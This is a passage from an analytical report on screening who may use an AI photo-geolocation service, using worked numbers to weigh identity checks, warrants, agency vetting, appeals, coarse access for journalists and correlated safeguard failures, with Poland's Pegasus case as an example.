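| Identity checks | 103 | 480 | 4.7 |
| Agency vetting | 240 | 451 | 1.9 |
| Warrant rule | 96 | 1,028 | 10.7 |

The warrant rule looks poor by this measure, but it stops 88 of the 93 rogue officials who reach it, and no other check stops many. Having a supervisor confirm each case would be less burdensome, but it wouldn't stop a rogue police chief.

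The order of the checks doesn't change who gets through, because the pass rates multiply, but it does affect the cost. An identity check costs a dollar or two, while confirming a warrant takes a member of staff several minutes, so the identity check should come first.

### Why most refusals are mistakes

The scheme turns away 2,398 people, and 82% of them are honest. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a formula that explains why. Pollanen was studying tools that predict which defendants will commit violence before trial, but the arithmetic applies to any attempt to pick out a rare group. For at least a share α of refusals to be correct when a share π of applicants are wrong users, the scheme needs

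LR ≥ α(1 − π) / ((1 − α)π)

The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more likely the scheme is to refuse a wrong user than an honest one. With π at 5%, LR must be at least 19 for half of the refusals to be correct. The scheme refuses 88% of wrong users and 21% of honest applicants, so its LR is only 4.3. To reach 19 while still refusing 88% of wrong users, it could refuse no more than 4.6% of honest applicants.

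American security agencies have the same problem when they use lie detectors to look for spies among their staff. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, described a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would fail about 1,600 people, nearly all of them innocent. A test that failed only about 40 people would miss eight of the spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the full study behind Fienberg's statement, found that the number of false alarms per spy depends far more on how rare spies are than on the test's accuracy or its pass mark.

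The study also warned that officials might relax other precautions because many of them believed a polygraph pass had "cleared" someone. The photo-location provider could make the same mistake. It has admitted 61 wrong users among 7,602 people and doesn't know which they are, so it still has to watch everyone's searches.

Refusing an applicant does less damage than accusing an employee of spying, because the provider can reconsider. Suppose all the refused officials appeal, and a reviewer reverses 70% of the mistaken refusals and 5% of the correct ones. The service would then refuse 5% of honest officials instead of 16%, and the wrong users' share would rise from 0.8% to just under 1%. The appeals are worthwhile if the reviewer has new evidence, such as the result of a call to a court. If the reviewer only rereads the same form, appeals will tend to favor the applicants who argue best, and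 these could include a security service, which can hire good lawyers.

### Changing the assumptions

| Change to the example | Persecuting officials admitted | Wrong users' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 0.8% |
| Agency vetting passes 60% of persecuting officials, not 20% | 168 | 2.2% |
| 900 persecuting officials apply, and 8,400 honest ones | 168 | 2.4% |
| Courts approve 30% of persecuting officials' requests, not 95% | 18 | 0.3% |
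| The same better courts, but no agency vetting | 88 | 1.2% |

The second row may be more realistic than the first, judging by how many vetted customers NSO later dropped. The provider can influence the third row, because where it advertises and sells partly determines how many persecuting institutions apply. It can also choose which courts' orders to accept, though it can't improve the courts themselves.

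In the table, better courts lower the approval rate a lot, but it would rise again if independent judges shared their government's view of its opponents, as the judge in Madrid may have done.

The averages also don't show how much depends on a few decisions, because a provider vets agencies rather than individuals. One mistake in vetting an agency could matter more than a year of careful identity checks. If the 300 persecuting officials came from 10 agencies of 30 people each, and each agency had a 20% chance of passing, two agencies would pass on average. But there would be about a one in nine chance that none passed and a one in eight chance that four or more did, in which case the provider would admit at least twice the average number of persecuting officials.

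Users also differ in how often they search. Suppose an honest official runs 20 searches a year and a persecuting one runs 200. The persecuting officials are then 0.8% of users but run about 7% of the searches. Capping every account at 50 searches a year would cut their share to less than 2%, and most honest officials would never reach the limit. The provider could raise the cap for a unit that explains why it needs more.

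A provider could replace some of these invented rates with real ones. Wybitul suggests trying access controls on a fraction of users first, to measure the inconvenience. Appeals would show how many honest applicants the scheme refuses, and testers with forged papers would show how many impostors it admits. These methods can't measure how often the scheme admits persecuting institutions. That rate is the most important in the example and the hardest to check, because a provider usually learns that it admitted such an institution when somebody finds a victim.

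### A separate route for journalists

The warrant rule excludes journalists, so the provider needs another way to let them in. Suppose journalists and human-rights researchers can use the service without a warrant if a sponsor, such as a press-freedom group, vouches for them. In return, the service gives them locations no more precise than a circle with a 25 km radius, and a reviewer outside the company reads every search they make.

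Coarse answers would still be useful to them. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave AI models 52 photographs that had never appeared online. The best models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 km, but none came close to reliably finding the exact spot, so people still had to do that. Journalists who already know how to pinpoint a location would lose some time but could keep working.

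An easier route will also attract the wrong people. Suppose sponsors approve 400 of the 500 journalists. All 100 impostors try this route, along with 50 persecuting officials whom the main route refused and who now pose as reporters. If one in five of these 150 applicants fools a sponsor, 30 get in. Wrong users make up 7% of the people admitted through the journalists' route, and their share of everyone the service admits rises from 0.8% to 1.1%.

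By that measure the scheme has become worse, although it now serves 400 journalists and the number of wrong users who can find a street has hardly changed. A single percentage is a poor way to judge a scheme because it counts someone who can learn a city the same as someone who can learn an address. The coarse route can still do serious harm if the city itself is the secret, as it may be for someone hiding from a violent partner, which is why reviewers read every search. If each of the 430 users ran 50 searches a year and each search took 15 minutes to review, the work would need fewer than three full-time reviewers.

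### When the layers fail together

Providers often justify using several controls by multiplying their failure rates, which assumes that the controls fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing.

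Safeguards can fail in the same ways even when different people build them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. In a later test of programs written by AI models, taking a majority vote of five programs gave less than half the improvement expected from independent ones.

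Used alone on all 500 wrong users, the identity checks in the worked example would pass 79%, agency vetting 50% and the warrant rule 59%. Independent checks with those rates would together let 117 wrong users through. The example's checks let through 61, because the warrant rule catches the rogue officials whom agency vetting misses, and agency vetting catches the persecuting officials whom the warrant rule misses.

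This advantage can disappear when one state controls the identity check, the court and the log. Suppose the 300 persecuting officials have to pass only three domestic safeguards to get a street address. Their agency confirms their identity, a local court issues the order and a local inspector reads the log. In testing, each safeguard on its own lets 60% of them through.

That finding fits two different situations. In the first, the safeguards work independently of each other. In the second, half of the officials come from states whose governments control all three safeguards, so they all pass all three. The other half come from states where only 20% of officials pass each safeguard.

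| Officials who get through | Safeguards work separately | One government controls all three in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 180 | 180 |
| All three | 65 | 151 |
| All three and a fourth domestic one like them | 39 | 150 |
| All three and a foreign check that stops 80% | 13 | 30 |

Testing each safeguard separately can't distinguish the two columns. In the second column, a fourth domestic safeguard stops one more person, while one check outside the government's control stops 121.

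Poland came close to matching the second column, according to evidence in the European Parliament's *Mission report following the delegation to Warsaw, Poland* (2022). Judges and prosecutors told the visiting members that people close to the governing party ran the security services. The justice minister was also the prosecutor general. The services sent their surveillance requests to Warsaw's criminal courts, where the government was replacing experienced judges and requests were not randomly assigned to judges.

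The state audit office discovered the Pegasus purchase from an invoice for 25 million zlotys, paid out of a fund for crime victims. But the services it audited vetted its auditors, and its president's office was searched by officers of the anti-corruption bureau, which had bought Pegasus. Krzysztof Brejza said that all his court cases over the spyware were still pending or had failed.

Most of these witnesses opposed the government. The justice ministry, the interior ministry and the anti-corruption bureau declined to meet the delegation. But a later European Court of Human Rights ruling against Poland supports what the witnesses said about the courts.

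Other countries have different patterns. The European Parliament's *Spyware*, which announces the inquiry's findings, accuses the governments of Poland and Hungary of dismantling independent oversight. It describes the abuse in Greece as opportunistic and credits Spain with an independent justice system. So a provider can't discount safeguards equally in every country. For each safeguard, it has to ask who could dismiss the person in charge.

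The check that finally worked in Poland came from abroad. Media reports in late 2021, recounted by aboutintel.eu, said that NSO had blacklisted the country, cutting off its agencies' access to Pegasus. Even so, Piotr Pytel, a former head of Polish military counterintelligence, told the European Parliament's delegation that the services were most likely still using Pegasus, a similar system or both.

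Extra layers can also make the people running them less careful. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates the political scientist Scott Sagan's theory of why adding guards can make a site less secure. One guard's error can undermine the others, each guard may leave the work to the rest, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. The simulation supported two of the three ideas. Something like the second happened in the Securus case, where every company in the chain relied on another to check the sheriff's documents. Each layer therefore needs a named person who would be responsible if it failed.

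### Comparing the controls

The table rates each control as a well-run provider might apply it to a hosted tool.

| Control | Impostor | Rogue official | Persecuting institution | Harm to honest users | Outside body it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting precision | Slows one search | Slows one search | Hinders bulk searches | Costs a detective time she may not have | None |
| Identity checks | Strong | Deters some | Weak, but shows who is applying | Shut out freelancers and exiles, and create files that others may steal | The employer or a sponsor |
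| Agency vetting | Weak | Weak | Strongest, if its record is known | Turns away honest police in refused states | Researchers and reporters who document abuse |
| Warrant | Strong, if the court confirms it | Strong | Weak where the government controls the court | Causes delay and excludes journalists | An independent court |
| Use-case vetting | Catches the careless | Useful, if someone confirms the case | Useful, if the provider knows the target's name | Exposes details of sensitive cases | A child-protection office, or police where the target lives |
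| Audit log | Finds odd patterns | Strong against repeated searches, weak against one | Useless if the institution reads it | Makes some staff reluctant to search | A reader the agency can't overrule |
| Cut-off | Prevents the next search | Prevents the next search | Prevents the next search, unless it has another supplier | Can interrupt urgent cases | Whoever finds the abuse, and a reviewer who decides quickly |

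No control is strong against all three wrong users. The last column shows what a provider would have to arrange before launch. Cutting off access depends on someone else finding the abuse, so a provider that threatens or sues the researchers who examine victims' phones weakens its own scheme.

### A checklist for judging a provider's scheme

A regulator, a reporter or a police force about to sign a contract could ask these questions. A provider with a serious scheme should be able to answer most of them in writing.

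1. What can an approved user do that a refused one can't do with other tools, and when did the provider last test this?
2. Who confirms an applicant's identity and job, apart from the applicant? The provider should find the contact details for itself.
3. Which agencies or countries has the provider refused, and why? If it has never refused one, it is probably relying on identity checks alone.
4. Who reads each warrant, and does the court confirm it? The answer should include how many orders the provider rejected last year.
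5. Can an approved user search for anything, or only for the picture and case that somebody approved?
6. If the user's own government wanted a search to succeed, which safeguards could still stop it? The provider should count all the safeguards that one government controls as one.
7. Who outside the agency reads the logs, how many searches do they read, and how many planted abuses did they catch in the last test?
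8. How many searches can one account run before someone asks why?
9. How long does a cut-off take, from the first credible allegation to the last possible search?
10. Who tells the person a wrong user has found, and how soon?
11. How many honest applicants does the scheme turn away, how long does an appeal take, and is there a route for people who investigate the state?
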